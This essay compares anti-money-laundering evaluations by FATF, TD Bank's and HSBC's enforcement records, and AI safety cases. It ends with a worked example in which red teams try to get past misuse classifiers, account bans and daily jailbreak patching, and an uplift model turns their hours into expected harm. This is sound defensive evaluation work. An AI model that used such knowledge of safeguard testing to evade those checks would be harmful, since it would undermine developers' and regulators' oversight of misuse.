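Malaysia is a clearer example of a country whose understanding of risk was stronger than its results. FATF's *Malaysia's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) lists it as compliant or largely compliant on all 40 Recommendations and credits it with a "sound understanding" of its risks. But smaller financial firms and non-financial businesses had "less developed risk awareness and mitigation measures", and the country had trouble turning laundering investigations into prosecutions and convictions. One reason was the investigation into 1MDB, a state investment company that lost vast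 sums to fraud. FATF concluded that Malaysia had shown it could handle a complicated, high-profile case but had less capacity to pursue others as a result.

Malaysia recovered about €8.11 billion in criminal assets between 2019 and February 2025, but its grade for asset recovery was only moderate. The Star's *Malaysia's 1MDB money laundering probe a significant achievement, says report* (2025) adds that 75% of the total was linked to 1MDB, most of it returned through civil forfeiture actions and settlements abroad. The remaining amount, roughly €2 billion, came largely from tax recovery. One large success is weak evidence that a system works routinely, and this also applies when an AI developer presents one well-documented disruption of a hacking group as proof that its monitoring works.

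Latvia did much better, with five high grades, five substantial and one moderate in FATF's *Latvia's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026). Its improvement since 2018 came partly from giving up risky business. According to MONEYVAL's *Latvia Sixth Round Mutual Evaluation Report*, the country is no longer a regional financial centre catering heavily to foreign customers. Giving up such customers removes a risk more reliably than trying to spot the criminals among them. An AI developer can do something similar by withdrawing a feature, and a regulator can check that quite easily.

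The one moderate grade concerned non-financial businesses. Latvia's tax agency, which supervises accountants and some lawyers, had rated the large majority of the firms it oversees as low risk, although the national and sectoral assessments pointed to higher risks. MONEYVAL told the agency to find out why. In AI, the equivalent would be a safety framework that treats cyberattacks as a severe risk while nearly every internal product review marks that risk as low. A regulator could find this mismatch by comparing the framework with the reviews.

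### A control that the United States withdrew

The US report reverses the usual pattern. According to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an opinion article that quotes the report at length, the US received high or substantial effectiveness ratings on nine of eleven outcomes but satisfactory technical grades on only 30 of 40 Recommendations. Strong enforcement agencies can evidently make up for some gaps in the rules. Similarly, an AI developer might have capable staff but sparse written policies, and a single combined score would hide both facts.

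The other two US outcomes received "low", the bottom grade. One covers non-financial businesses and was rated low because lawyers, accountants and estate agents remain outside comprehensive anti-money-laundering duties. The other is transparency of ownership, which was also low in 2016. Between the two ratings, the United States introduced a control that required companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN from January 2024, and domestic companies filed about 15 million reports. FinCEN exempted those companies in March 2025, made the exemption permanent in August 2026, and has asked the National Archives for authority to dispose of the reports, citing privacy, information security and public trust.

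The reporting requirement operated for just over a year before most of it was removed. FATF found that the United States "did not demonstrate that the substantially narrowed reporting scope remains proportionate" to its risks, and it now wants the exemption for US persons removed. An evaluation early in 2025 could have described a large new reporting system, and readers might have relied on that description for years. AI developers can change their controls with a software update, so a rating would need an expiry date, and developers would need to report when they withdraw a control.

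### Do the ratings measure laundering?

Critics make the more basic objection that even accurate grades may be little guide to whether there is less laundering. In *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014), Terence Halliday, Michael Levi and Peter Reuter argued that evaluators lacked a clear account of how the measures they checked would reduce laundering or the crimes behind it. Evaluators also made little systematic use of data and didn't weigh benefits against costs, so they relied mostly on expert judgement. The fourth round had barely begun in 2014, so this is mainly evidence about older reviews, but the grades are still decided by judgement.

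In *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* (2018), the financial crime researcher Ronald Pol argued that many of the "outcomes" in FATF's new ratings are really activities and outputs. An increase in laundering investigations, for example, is an output, while an outcome would be less crime or less harm from it. In 2020 he estimated that the worldwide system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the money recovered. These estimates rest on rough guesses about total criminal income, and recovered money doesn't capture crimes that the controls deterred. But even if both figures were off by a factor of ten, the system would still affect less than 1% of criminal finances, and compliance would cost more than ten times the money recovered.

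The new reports give Pol some support. FATF's Key Recommended Actions for Malaysia include a sustained increase in laundering prosecutions and convictions, which measures activity. For Belgium, they include more resources and better technology for investigators, which are inputs. Latvia received a substantial grade for investigating and prosecuting terrorist financing, although it hadn't prosecuted anyone for it. Assessors considered the risk low and may well have judged sensibly, but they relied on signs of readiness, such as training and the handling of a few suspected cases, rather than measured results.

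On the other hand, assessors did more than count activity. Malaysia's billions would have earned a better grade if they had.

Defenders of the ratings can fairly reply that nobody can measure laundering directly, so nobody can calculate the share prevented, and a careful judgement about whether banks check their customers is more useful than a precise but unfounded number. But researchers can test some of the controls directly. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as would-be customers and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies, asking for shell companies whose owners would be hard to trace. Nearly half of the replies included no request for proper identification. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries, and American firms did particularly badly. The American result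 agrees with FATF's judgement, since FATF has twice given the United States its lowest grade for transparency of ownership.

AI regulators are better placed to run such tests. A tester can send a model thousands of dangerous requests and record how many get through, how much skill the successful attacks took, and whether the answers would help an attacker. The total harm a safeguard prevents is as hard to measure as money laundering, but a regulator that can measure how well the safeguard resists attack has little reason to accept counts of activity instead.

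### Consistency, politics and preparation

A grade based on judgement is only useful if different assessors would give roughly the same one. FATF has reviewers check drafts for consistency, but it sends only one team to each country, so there is no second set of grades to compare. Comparing countries is the next best check, and the results for asset recovery are puzzling. Latvia seized over €3 billion, mostly in connection with one bank's liquidation, and confiscated over €300 million. MONEYVAL acknowledged the gap between the two sums but still gave Latvia a high grade. Malaysia recovered far more, also mostly from one affair, and FATF gave it a moderate grade.

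The difference in ratings may be justified. Latvia is a much smaller country, assessors judge results against each country's risks, and court cases there were still pending. Latvia had also made asset recovery a policy priority and reformed its institutions accordingly. But different teams from different bodies wrote the two reports, which could explain some of the difference between "high" and "moderate". A regulator with only a handful of AI developers to rate could test for this by giving two teams the same evidence, having them grade it separately, and publishing how often they disagreed.

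Anyone can make this comparison because FATF and MONEYVAL publish their reasons as well as their grades. Publishing reasons is the best defence of expert judgement, since outsiders can't check a grade without them. AI developers will want to keep some evidence secret, often legitimately, and the more they withhold, the less outsiders can check an assessor's judgement. A second set of assessors with full access would then matter more.

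Political influence is harder to detect. Governments adopt one another's reports by consensus and can agree to change a grade, so they have an opportunity to do each other favours. On average, 43% of FATF members' effectiveness grades are good, compared with 14% for other countries. That gap could reflect leniency towards members, but members also tend to be richer and to have larger, better-equipped agencies, and the averages alone can't show which explanation is right. The US received two grades of "low" despite its influence, so powerful countries don't always avoid bad grades.

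A government can still influence how people hear about its grades. FATF's Plenary adopted the US report in October. According to Pycraft, the US Treasury announced this on November 6 under a headline about FATF recognising the effectiveness of the US system. The report, with its two low grades, came out 25 days later. An AI developer that saw its assessment weeks before the public did would have the same opportunity, so the regulator should publish the grades and reasons on the day it lets anyone discuss them. It should also keep rival developers, and any ministry that wants its national champion to do well, out of the grading.

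Countries prepare for their evaluations too. In FATF's sample of 59 reports, nearly two-thirds of countries had completed their risk assessments in the year before the assessors' visit, and about a fifth in the last six months before it. The upcoming visit probably prompted many of these assessments. Countries can also find guidance on what impresses assessors. The trade publication AML Intelligence (2026) presents Latvia's report as a practitioner's handbook and goes through its lessons outcome by outcome.

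Some of this preparation is useful. A country that finally assesses its risks because inspectors are coming has still assessed them, and a country that copies Latvia's checks on company owners may end up with better checks. But it is hard to tell lasting work from work done for the visit. A long run of dated records helps, because a government or a developer can write a new policy in a month but can't produce three years of genuine case files that quickly. A regulator could therefore give most weight to records from before the developer knew which control would be examined.

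Rating results separately exposed problems that a review of the laws would have missed. Malaysia would have had an almost spotless report, and Belgium a good one, if only their laws had been rated. It is less certain that exposing a problem leads a country to fix it. Latvia went from low to high on two outcomes, including transparency of ownership, between 2018 and its latest report, but it was also closing much of its foreign banking business under strong political pressure. Belgium's prosecutors and courts received moderate grades, had ten years to respond, and then received the same grades again.

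## How bank supervisors test whether a firm has fixed its controls

Bank supervision is a closer model for AI developers than FATF's ratings, because a supervisor examines a single company and FATF rates countries. A bank examiner can read and compare the bank's alert rules, case files and budgets. If the failures are serious, the supervisor can issue a formal order and keep it in force until the bank proves that it has fixed them.

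TD Bank's failures are unusually well documented. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) quotes internal memos, messages and budget discussions from more than a decade. TD admitted only the facts in its plea agreement with the Justice Department and neither admitted nor denied the rest, so much of this detail is FinCEN's account, which no court has tested. The account is still specific enough to show what an examiner could have found at each step.

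### Testing the monitoring system

A bank's monitoring software creates an alert when a customer's payment, or a series of payments, matches a rule. Investigators review the alert and decide whether to send FinCEN a suspicious activity report. Examiners need to test the whole sequence, starting with whether the payments reach the software.

To test coverage, an examiner lists every product, payment type and customer group and traces each one into the software. This test would have exposed the largest failure at TD. The software lacked the codes it needed to monitor 98% of domestic payments through ACH, a network that carries wages, bill payments and many other transfers between US banks. It also missed nearly all cheques and similar instruments.

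A 2017 internal review stated that TD had "no active ACH monitoring" for domestic payments. Later reviews listed ACH as covered because the software screened the small share of ACH payments that crossed borders. Nobody had traced the payments to check. An examiner who compared only the reviews might have concluded that TD had closed the gap.

The same check applies to customers. In 2019, TD staff found 1.6 million customers who had never received a risk score, and a small sample suggested that over 200,000 of them might be high-risk. A committee of executives discussed how staff should agree on what to tell regulators, but recommended against any special effort to fix the problem, partly because it would compete with other projects.

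The examiner then looks at the alert rules and their thresholds. For the payment service Zelle, TD relied on a rule designed for wire transfers, which created an alert when a personal account received at least $10,000 in two or more transfers within five business days. But Zelle payments were limited to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in any 30 days, so a single sender could trigger the rule only by sending the full 30-day limit within five business days. TD expected only a handful of alerts a month, yet it repeatedly cited the rule to a regulator as an example of its Zelle monitoring, without giving the thresholds. A list of rules is therefore weak evidence unless it includes the thresholds and alert counts.

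An examiner can test a threshold by having investigators review some payments just below it. If many look suspicious, the threshold is too high. For years, TD focused its own tests on reducing false alarms. When managers reviewed which high-risk countries the rules should cover, they approved only changes that wouldn't increase the number of false alarms, so staff could remove countries but couldn't add any.

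The examiner next takes a sample of individual alerts and follows each one from detection to the final report or the decision not to file one. This tests the investigators' judgement as well as the software, and it can reveal poor reports that a simple count would treat as successes. TD investigators closed alerts on a group of supposed precious-metals dealers if the other party's name contained a word like "jewels", because they assumed that two firms in the same trade were doing ordinary business. In another case, branch staff warned that two members of a laundering network were "working together" to deposit cash. TD filed a report with FinCEN, but it didn't explain this clearly.

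No sample of alerts, however large, can include payments that never created an alert. Examiners can get around this by working backwards from a known crime. In 2011, TD managers "paused" a rule on large cash deposits by businesses, supposedly for a short time, but it stayed off for at least a decade. Had it been on, it would have created more than 150 alerts on the precious-metals group. An AI regulator could work backwards from a misuse case that the developer learned about from the police or a journalist, asking which safeguard should have caught it and whether that safeguard was on.

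Staffing determines whether anyone acts on the alerts. In 2018, TD had more than 70,000 alerts waiting for review. It eventually hired enough people to clear them, but the investigators then recommended closing more accounts, and the team that handled closures fell behind. For a time, one person reviewed all requests to close retail accounts. From 2018 to 2021, customers whose accounts were waiting for closure received more than $5 billion. Managers' status reports could show one queue as "green" when the delay had moved to the next.

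Lastly, examiners check the bank's own independent testing. When TD's auditors tested its process for assessing money-laundering risk, they checked whether controls existed but not whether staff used them properly. Even good testing is of little use if nobody has to act on the results. In 2020 the auditors gave the anti-money-laundering function a high-risk rating, largely because reviews of alert rules were overdue. A senior manager agreed that the missing rules were a "glaring risk" and cited the budget.

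### What TD knew, and for how long

TD kept several gaps open for years after its staff had identified them.

| Gap | When staff or managers knew | What TD did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheques deposited by phone | The bank knew in 2011 that it lacked the codes and rules to monitor them. | It was still repairing its monitoring of cheques in October 2024. |
| Domestic ACH payments | Staff proposed a rule in 2012, and a senior manager rejected it. | Repairs were unfinished in October 2024. |
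| Accounts that take cash in one place and pay it out in another | Staff identified customers doing this in spring 2019, six years after TD had switched off two relevant rules. | It added a manual check about two years later but still had no automated rule in October 2024. |
| Zelle | Staff identified laundering risks before the launch in April 2017. | It added a dedicated rule in February 2023. |

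Money was the main obstacle. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* blames the bank's flat budget, or "flat cost paradigm". According to FinCEN, TD's global head of anti-money-laundering and its chief US anti-money-laundering officer sometimes listed staying within that budget as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments. In 2021, managers called developing new rules "regrettable spend" unless it was absolutely required.

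The board of TD's US parent company heard about understaffing and about delays to a software upgrade. But FinCEN found no evidence that anyone had told the boards or executive management about the gaps in monitoring until late in the period. A regulator that asks only a company's board could get an honest answer and still miss gaps like these.

In 2023, TD compared its old monitoring software with the replacement it was preparing. One presentation showed that the new system would cover an additional $220 billion of transactions a month. Executives saw at least four such presentations between August 2023 and February 2024. They did not add temporary controls or tell regulators, and TD began to address the gaps only after a regulator found out. This is much stronger evidence against TD than its general knowledge of laundering risk, because the bank had measured a particular weakness and had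 not fixed it. An AI regulator could similarly ask what a developer did in the weeks after its worst internal test results.

FinCEN had also penalised TD before, in 2013, for failing to report suspicious payments in a Ponzi scheme, a failure partly due to poor staff training. From 2018 to 2023, the bank processed over $300 million for another Ponzi scheme and began filing reports on it only after an inquiry from law enforcement.

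The October 2024 penalties were far larger. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2024), TD agreed to pay the Justice Department a $1.43 billion criminal penalty and forfeit another $452.4 million. It also agreed to civil penalties of $1.3 billion to FinCEN, $450 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), its main US supervisor, and $123.5 million to the Federal Reserve. Some payments counted towards more than one penalty, so the total was just over $3 billion. TD received five years' probation as well.

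The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) also bars TD's two US banks from growing beyond their combined assets of September 30, 2024 until they comply. If they miss the deadline, the OCC can make them cut those assets by up to 7%, and by up to 7% more for each further year of non-compliance. Unlike a fine, the cap costs the banks more the longer they take to fix their controls.

### Closing a formal order

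To get an order closed, a firm usually starts by finding the cause of the failure and finishes by showing that the fix lasts. A mistake early in this process can waste years of work.

TD blamed its poor monitoring on technology, but FinCEN concluded that the root causes were severe underinvestment and a piecemeal approach to problems. Acting on its own diagnosis, TD began upgrading its software in late 2016. It finished in December 2019, more than two years late, and almost immediately started considering a replacement. It paused changes to its alert rules during the upgrade, and later added no new rules for four years while it moved to the replacement. TD left gaps in its monitoring open because it was working on new software. An AI developer could make the same mistake by neglecting the classifier it already uses while it builds a better one.

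Once the cause is clear, the bank writes a plan. The OCC gave TD 120 days to submit one that listed each corrective action, a timeline and the people responsible. The examiner in charge has to state in writing that the OCC doesn't object to the plan. TD needs the same clearance for any major change, so it can't move a deadline on its own. Every quarter, managers report progress to the board, which passes the report to the examiner.

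The implementation requirements address the same points as the examiner's tests. TD must check the data entering its monitoring system from every product and test its thresholds regularly. It must also find any payments outside the automated system and monitor them manually. If a backlog develops, managers must report it to the board in writing, and the OCC gets a copy within ten days.

In *validation*, people who didn't build the control check that the correction works as intended. TD's internal auditors validate individual corrections, and an outside consultant assesses the whole programme. The consultant must send its report to the OCC and TD's board at the same time, so the bank can't soften the final version first. The OCC then does its own verification.

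Even after corrections are validated, the OCC requires "sufficient passage of time" for TD to demonstrate that they remain effective. It sets no number of months, which is probably sensible because daily payment screening can produce a track record quickly, while a yearly risk assessment might need two or three cycles.

Release from an order is good evidence of a repair only if the supervisor ended the order because the bank had fixed its controls. The OCC (2026) also ends enforcement actions when the unmet requirements have become outdated or irrelevant, or when it moves them into a new order. *Fed ends enforcement action against United Texas Bank* (Campbell, 2026) describes a bank that the Federal Reserve had cited over money-laundering concerns. The bank had recently converted to a national charter, which moves a bank under the OCC's supervision, so the end of the Federal Reserve's order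 doesn't by itself show that the bank's controls work. An AI regulator should publish its reason for closing a case.

### Lookbacks and monitors

A *lookback* is a review of past activity to find what a faulty control missed. Repairing TD's software helps with future payments, but the police still lack reports on past ones, so FinCEN required an independent consultant to review transactions from 2018 until the new monitoring system is fully in place. The review must cover Zelle and similar services, high-risk countries, and payments that created no alert because of the gaps in monitoring. The final report is due by April 2027, and TD must file every suspicious activity report that the consultant recommends.

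The OCC ordered its own lookback, which also examines the quality of TD's past reports and the bank's decisions not to file. If the bank rejects the consultant's advice on a case, the consultant must list the case and the bank's reasons.

Lookbacks also show how much the old control missed, which testing the new control can't show. An AI developer that improves a misuse classifier could run it over stored conversations from the previous year and count the serious cases that the old version missed. This only works if the developer has kept the conversations, but deleting them promptly protects users' privacy, so a regulator would have to decide in advance which records developers should keep and for how long.

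TD must also accept monitors, outsiders who check its work and report to the government. The Justice Department's monitorship lasts three years and FinCEN's lasts four. FinCEN chooses its monitor from at least three candidates proposed by TD. TD pays this monitor but can't employ the monitor's firm for two years afterwards. FinCEN can extend the term by up to a year if the work isn't done.

FinCEN's monitor conducts at least four reviews. The monitor sets the scope in the first, examines TD's plan to carry out the recommended changes in the second, validates the work in the third, and decides in the last whether it can certify the programme. The third review does not have to begin until TD has filed the missing reports from the lookback. If everyone uses the time allowed, the third review's results will arrive in spring 2028, and the final review will come after that.

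The certification has limits. It covers whether the programme is "reasonably designed and implemented" to prevent and detect violations, not how much money laundering TD stops. The monitor can rely on TD's own tests if it trusts their quality. The reports will normally stay confidential, so outsiders may see the conclusion without the evidence.

### TD's progress by the end of 2026

On December 3, 2026, TD gave an update on repairs to its US anti-money-laundering controls. Chief executive Raymond Chun said the bank was increasingly turning to "sustainability and validation" and expected to deliver its planned corrective actions in 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). Leo Salom, who runs the US business, said the programme was much stronger than a year earlier. TD spent $561 million on the repairs in 2026 and expects to spend $350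 million to $400 million in 2027.

These are the bank's own statements, made on an earnings call. The spending shows that TD has given up its flat budget, at least for now, but it doesn't show that the new controls catch launderers. The planned fall in spending is ambiguous. A fall is normal near the end of a project, because building a system should cost more than running it. But TD is also cutting costs across the company, and has beaten its savings target by almost 90%, partly by using fewer outside contractors. Given TD's history, a supervisor would want to know whether any of those savings came from the teams that review alerts.

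Place (2026), in *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches*, reported that TD's US profits were rising rapidly and that the bank planned to open 100 new branches there. TD needs the OCC's clearance to open any of them, so the OCC's decisions may be the first public sign of how much it trusts the bank's fixes to its controls.

### HSBC's ten years

HSBC's case shows how long the last stages can take. In December 2012 it agreed to pay about $1.9 billion after admitting that its American bank had failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican affiliate. The American bank had put Mexico in its lowest risk category. Drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through HSBC. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after five years if HSBC met their conditions, including accepting an outside monitor.

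HSBC told shareholders in its annual report for 2016 that the monitor had significant concerns about the pace of the bank's work and weaknesses in its systems. Prosecutors still dropped the charges when the agreement expired in December 2017, but the Federal Reserve kept its own order in place until August 2022.

In December 2021, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined HSBC £63.9 million for weaknesses in its British transaction monitoring between March 2010 and March 2018. HSBC had tested and updated its thresholds poorly and hadn't properly checked that the data entering the system was accurate and complete. These serious faults in a basic control lasted throughout the five-year agreement, even though the bank had a monitor and faced criminal charges. The monitor was of some use, since it had warned about the bank's systems, but the end of a monitorship is weak evidence that all of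 a bank's controls work.

AI developers replace their models too quickly for a ten-year test, so a regulator could instead require a good record over several models in a row. That record would show whether the developer reliably rebuilds its safeguards for each new model, which matters more than how long any single classifier lasts.

### Must the bank prove that the repair lasts?

The Federal Reserve has moved away from the approach in the OCC's order on TD. In November 2025, it told its examiners to stop repeating a bank's own validation work if they had rated the bank's internal audit satisfactory. It also told them not to keep a finding or order open just to see whether a completed repair lasts. They should close it, then monitor the bank and hold the bank accountable if the problem returns.

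The Federal Reserve's *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), revised in April, lets examiners do their own validation in more cases, such as when supervisory staff have found the bank's internal audit ineffective. According to Orrick's summary (2026), examiners must end a requirement "as promptly as possible" after the bank fixes the problem, and must issue a new finding or take stronger action if the fix doesn't last.

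There are good reasons for the new policy. Examiners who repeat competent audit work have less time for other banks, and a bank that has fixed a problem but can't get the order lifted may have less incentive to fix the next one quickly. After closing an order, examiners still check whether the repairs last.

Closing early depends on examiners and the bank's auditors noticing a relapse. TD's auditors missed the largest gaps in its monitoring. TD's growth cap would also be a much weaker incentive if the OCC lifted it before seeing whether the repairs held. Closing early seems reasonable for a small fault at a bank whose auditors have a good record, but much riskier for a firm with a history of unfinished repairs, or for an AI developer whose internal audit team is too new to have one.

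If a bank identifies a serious deficiency itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair, Federal Reserve examiners will also, by default, record a milder "supervisory observation" instead of a formal finding, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026). This rule should make banks more willing to admit faults. But TD identified many of its own faults and started several repairs, so a regulator using the rule would need to check that repairs continue.

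### What counts as an effective programme

US prosecutors ask three broad questions about a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it and what penalty to seek. The Justice Department sets them out in *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, which it last updated in September 2024:

1. Is the programme well designed?
2. Does the company apply it earnestly and in good faith, with enough resources and authority for it to function?
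3. Does it work in practice?

TD did badly on all three. It used a wire-transfer rule for Zelle, kept its budget flat as its business grew, and failed to monitor most of its payments. The second question is the easiest to miss in an AI setting. A developer could have a well-designed monitoring system but a safety team that lacks the staff to read the alerts or the authority to delay a launch. The 2024 update also suggests that prosecutors compare the technology a company uses to make money with the technology it gives its compliance staff, and a regulator could make nearly the same comparison at an AI developer.

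Prosecutors don't treat a single violation as proof that a programme failed, since no programme prevents every violation. They assess the programme both as it was at the time of the offence and as it is when they decide. A company can therefore earn credit for repairs, though what happened before still counts.

The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, proposed a somewhat different test in its 2019 statement on effectiveness. Supervisors would ask whether a bank complies with the law, gives government agencies highly useful information in priority areas, and has reasonable, risk-based controls against criminal use of its services. The group wanted them to give less weight to the technical details of a bank's processes and more to results, including whether its reports help the police.

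Some evidence supports the banks' complaint. A 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, surveyed 19 of them. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. That figure understates the reports' value, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. But banks clearly spend much effort on alerts that produce nothing useful.

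However, a report's usefulness to the police is hard to test if banks rarely learn what happened to their reports. Such a test would also miss the payments a bank never monitored. TD, for example, could have sent excellent reports on the small part of its business that its software covered. The Wolfsberg Group's members, who include HSBC, would also benefit from lighter supervision, so its proposal needs the same scrutiny as one from any other industry.

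FinCEN has been trying to write an effectiveness standard into its rules since Congress passed the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. A 2024 proposal would have required programmes to be "effective, risk-based, and reasonably designed". The April 2026 proposal, still not final in late October, distinguishes between establishing a programme and maintaining it. TD's failures would include both kinds, since its missing ACH rules were a design fault and its backlog of 70,000 alerts was a failure to carry out the programme.

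Other supervisors have already changed their priorities. In August 2026, the OCC revised its enforcement policy (OCC, 2026), and its head, Jonathan Gould, said examiners should put material financial risks and substantive legal violations ahead of concerns about "policies, process, documentation, and other nonfinancial risks". Supporters expect banks to move staff from paperwork to real threats. Opponents can reply that weak processes are often the only warning before a substantive violation, so a supervisor who waits for the violation will act too late to prevent it.

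Banks still face large penalties. Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* describes a $1.2 billion settlement between Bank of America and the Treasury over anti-money-laundering failures. This suggests that enforcement can continue under lighter rules, but a settlement mostly concerns conduct from years earlier, so it can't show how strict examiners are now.

TD's records suggest that it is more useful to separate necessary records from useless ones than to separate results from paperwork. When a regulator discovered that the bank wasn't monitoring domestic ACH payments, TD replied that it had always considered them low-risk. The bank later searched for the analysis behind that decision and found none. It had in fact put ACH in a high-risk group of products in 2017, then lowered the rating to medium a year later without recording why. Without a rule that banks must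 document such choices, the regulator would have found it much harder to reject the excuse. A standard based on effectiveness cuts useless work if it lets a bank drop reports that nobody reads, but it lowers the bar if it also lets the bank stop recording why it left a risk uncovered.

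## What a safety case must show about a control

TD Bank could not find the analysis behind its decision to leave domestic ACH payments unmonitored. A developer that writes a safety case has to set out the reasoning for a decision so that someone else can check it before the decision takes effect. For a control, the developer has to explain why the test results, logs and procedures show that the risk is acceptable.

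A safety case has seven main parts. The examples here are invented and concern a classifier that blocks hacking requests.

| Part | What the developer writes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top claim | The outcome it says it has achieved | The model adds very little to the yearly risk of a serious cyberattack. |
| Context | The conditions under which the claim holds | This version of the model, on the company's own app, with the classifier on |
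| Sub-claims | Smaller claims that together make the top claim true | Unskilled attackers give up before they get past the classifier. |
| Argument | The reasoning from evidence to claim | The testers had more skill than these attackers and still needed weeks. |
| Evidence | Data that others can inspect | Records of every attempt the testers made |
| Assumptions | Things it takes as true without proving them | Attackers don't share their methods. |
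| Defeaters | Reasons the argument could fail | Someone posts a working jailbreak online. |

The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a published template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests on evidence with no reasoning in between. Using Anthropic's 99% figure for its new classifier to show that Fable 5 is hard to misuse would leave the same gap, because Anthropic would still have to explain why the Amazon technique is representative of other techniques.

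The context of a safety case defines when the case stops applying. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of improvements in the tools and prompts that people use with the model, and for some further training. If changes exceed those margins, the developer has to write a new case. The sketch defines unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Testing alone could not confirm a probability that small, so the case has to rely mostly on argument. Buhl and colleagues also assume that a system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise, which is roughly the burden of proof that FATF places on countries.

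### From nuclear plants to AI models

Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965, according to Risktec's *Regulatory reform*. Other dangerous industries mostly adopted them after disasters, such as the chemical accidents at Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Before adopting safety cases, companies had largely shown that a plant was safe by following design rules. Critics argued that a company could follow all of these rules without thinking hard about how its own plant might fail.

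Aviation and defence also adopted safety cases. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Conduct of Hazard Identification, Risk Assessment* (2010) covers how to produce them, and the UK Ministry of Defence uses them when deciding whether to issue safety certificates. Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to the claims and evidence that support it. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form.

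There is little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that such evidence is difficult to produce because the accidents are rare. Most practitioners believe that safety cases work, but anti-money-laundering rules are in a similar position, so the method's popularity is weak evidence that it works.

In 2024, two groups of researchers, one of them Buhl's, proposed safety cases for frontier AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, made them a research priority that year. For the models of that time, the simplest argument was *inability*, meaning that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that once a model has dangerous capabilities, the developer needs a different case, based on measures that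 prevent misuse. According to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said by August 2025 that their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities. Safety cases for models like these depend mostly on controls.

### A worked example for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical developer. Its top-level claim is that an AI assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the expected amount of large-scale harm above a threshold, T. The paper leaves the type of harm and the value of T for the developer to fill in.

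The safety case covers a narrow context. People use the assistant through the company's own service, so they can't remove its safeguards. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause harm by one particular route. Even a flawless case would not address the risk from a well-funded group.

The hypothetical developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, runs one classifier on what users ask and another on what the model answers, checks users' identities, and bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if a novice could afford them. Every 24 hours, it retrains the model and the classifiers against newly found jailbreaks, a step called *vulnerability patching*. To find out whether this design has any effect, the developer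 hires a *red team*, people whose job is to get past the safeguards.

The measurement goes like this:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests, chosen to represent what an attacker would need to know.
2. Each tester tries to get useful answers to as many of them as possible, in any order and with any wording.
3. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the model would give without safeguards.
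4. The developer plots the requests each tester has fulfilled against the hours that tester has spent, then combines the curves and extends them to longer periods.

The result measures how much effort an attacker needs, which is more useful than a success rate. Even if safeguards block 99% of attempts, a patient attacker with an automated script may need only an afternoon to get through. A curve that starts to rise only after 200 hours is better evidence that a novice would give up, although the curve is statistically unreliable if there are few testers.

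Clymer and colleagues try to make the test *conservative*, meaning that its errors should overstate the risk. Testers can start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. Testers can also use the internet, other AI models and a budget for buying jailbreaks. They earn bonuses for succeeding and own no shares in the developer, because a shareholder might prefer the model to pass.

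Bans and patching are harder to test fairly. A banned tester produces no more data, so the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score instead. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use.

Daily patching creates another mismatch between testing and real attacks. A real attacker who finds a jailbreak might use it for only a few requests before the next update removes it, but a tester could work through the whole set of requests in one day. So the developer also patches after every three requests a tester fulfils, on the assumption that a novice couldn't benefit from more than three in a day. This correction is reasonable if the assumption holds, but if attackers could use thirty answers a day, the test would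 make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

### From testers' hours to expected harm

The developer still has to work out whether 200 hours is enough. Clymer and colleagues use an *uplift model*, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds to what attackers could do without it. The yearly risk in any scenario is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after t days. The developer calculates R once with no assistant and once with the safeguarded one. The difference is the uplift, which has to stay below T.

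The red team's results enter through p(t). The developer first uses tests of the model without safeguards to estimate how quickly an attacker would progress. It then delays that progress by the time spent on evasion:

chance with safeguards after (r/Q + E(r)) days = chance without safeguards after r/Q days.

Here r is the number of requests the attacker has made, Q is the number of requests a day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time it takes to get past the safeguards for all r requests.

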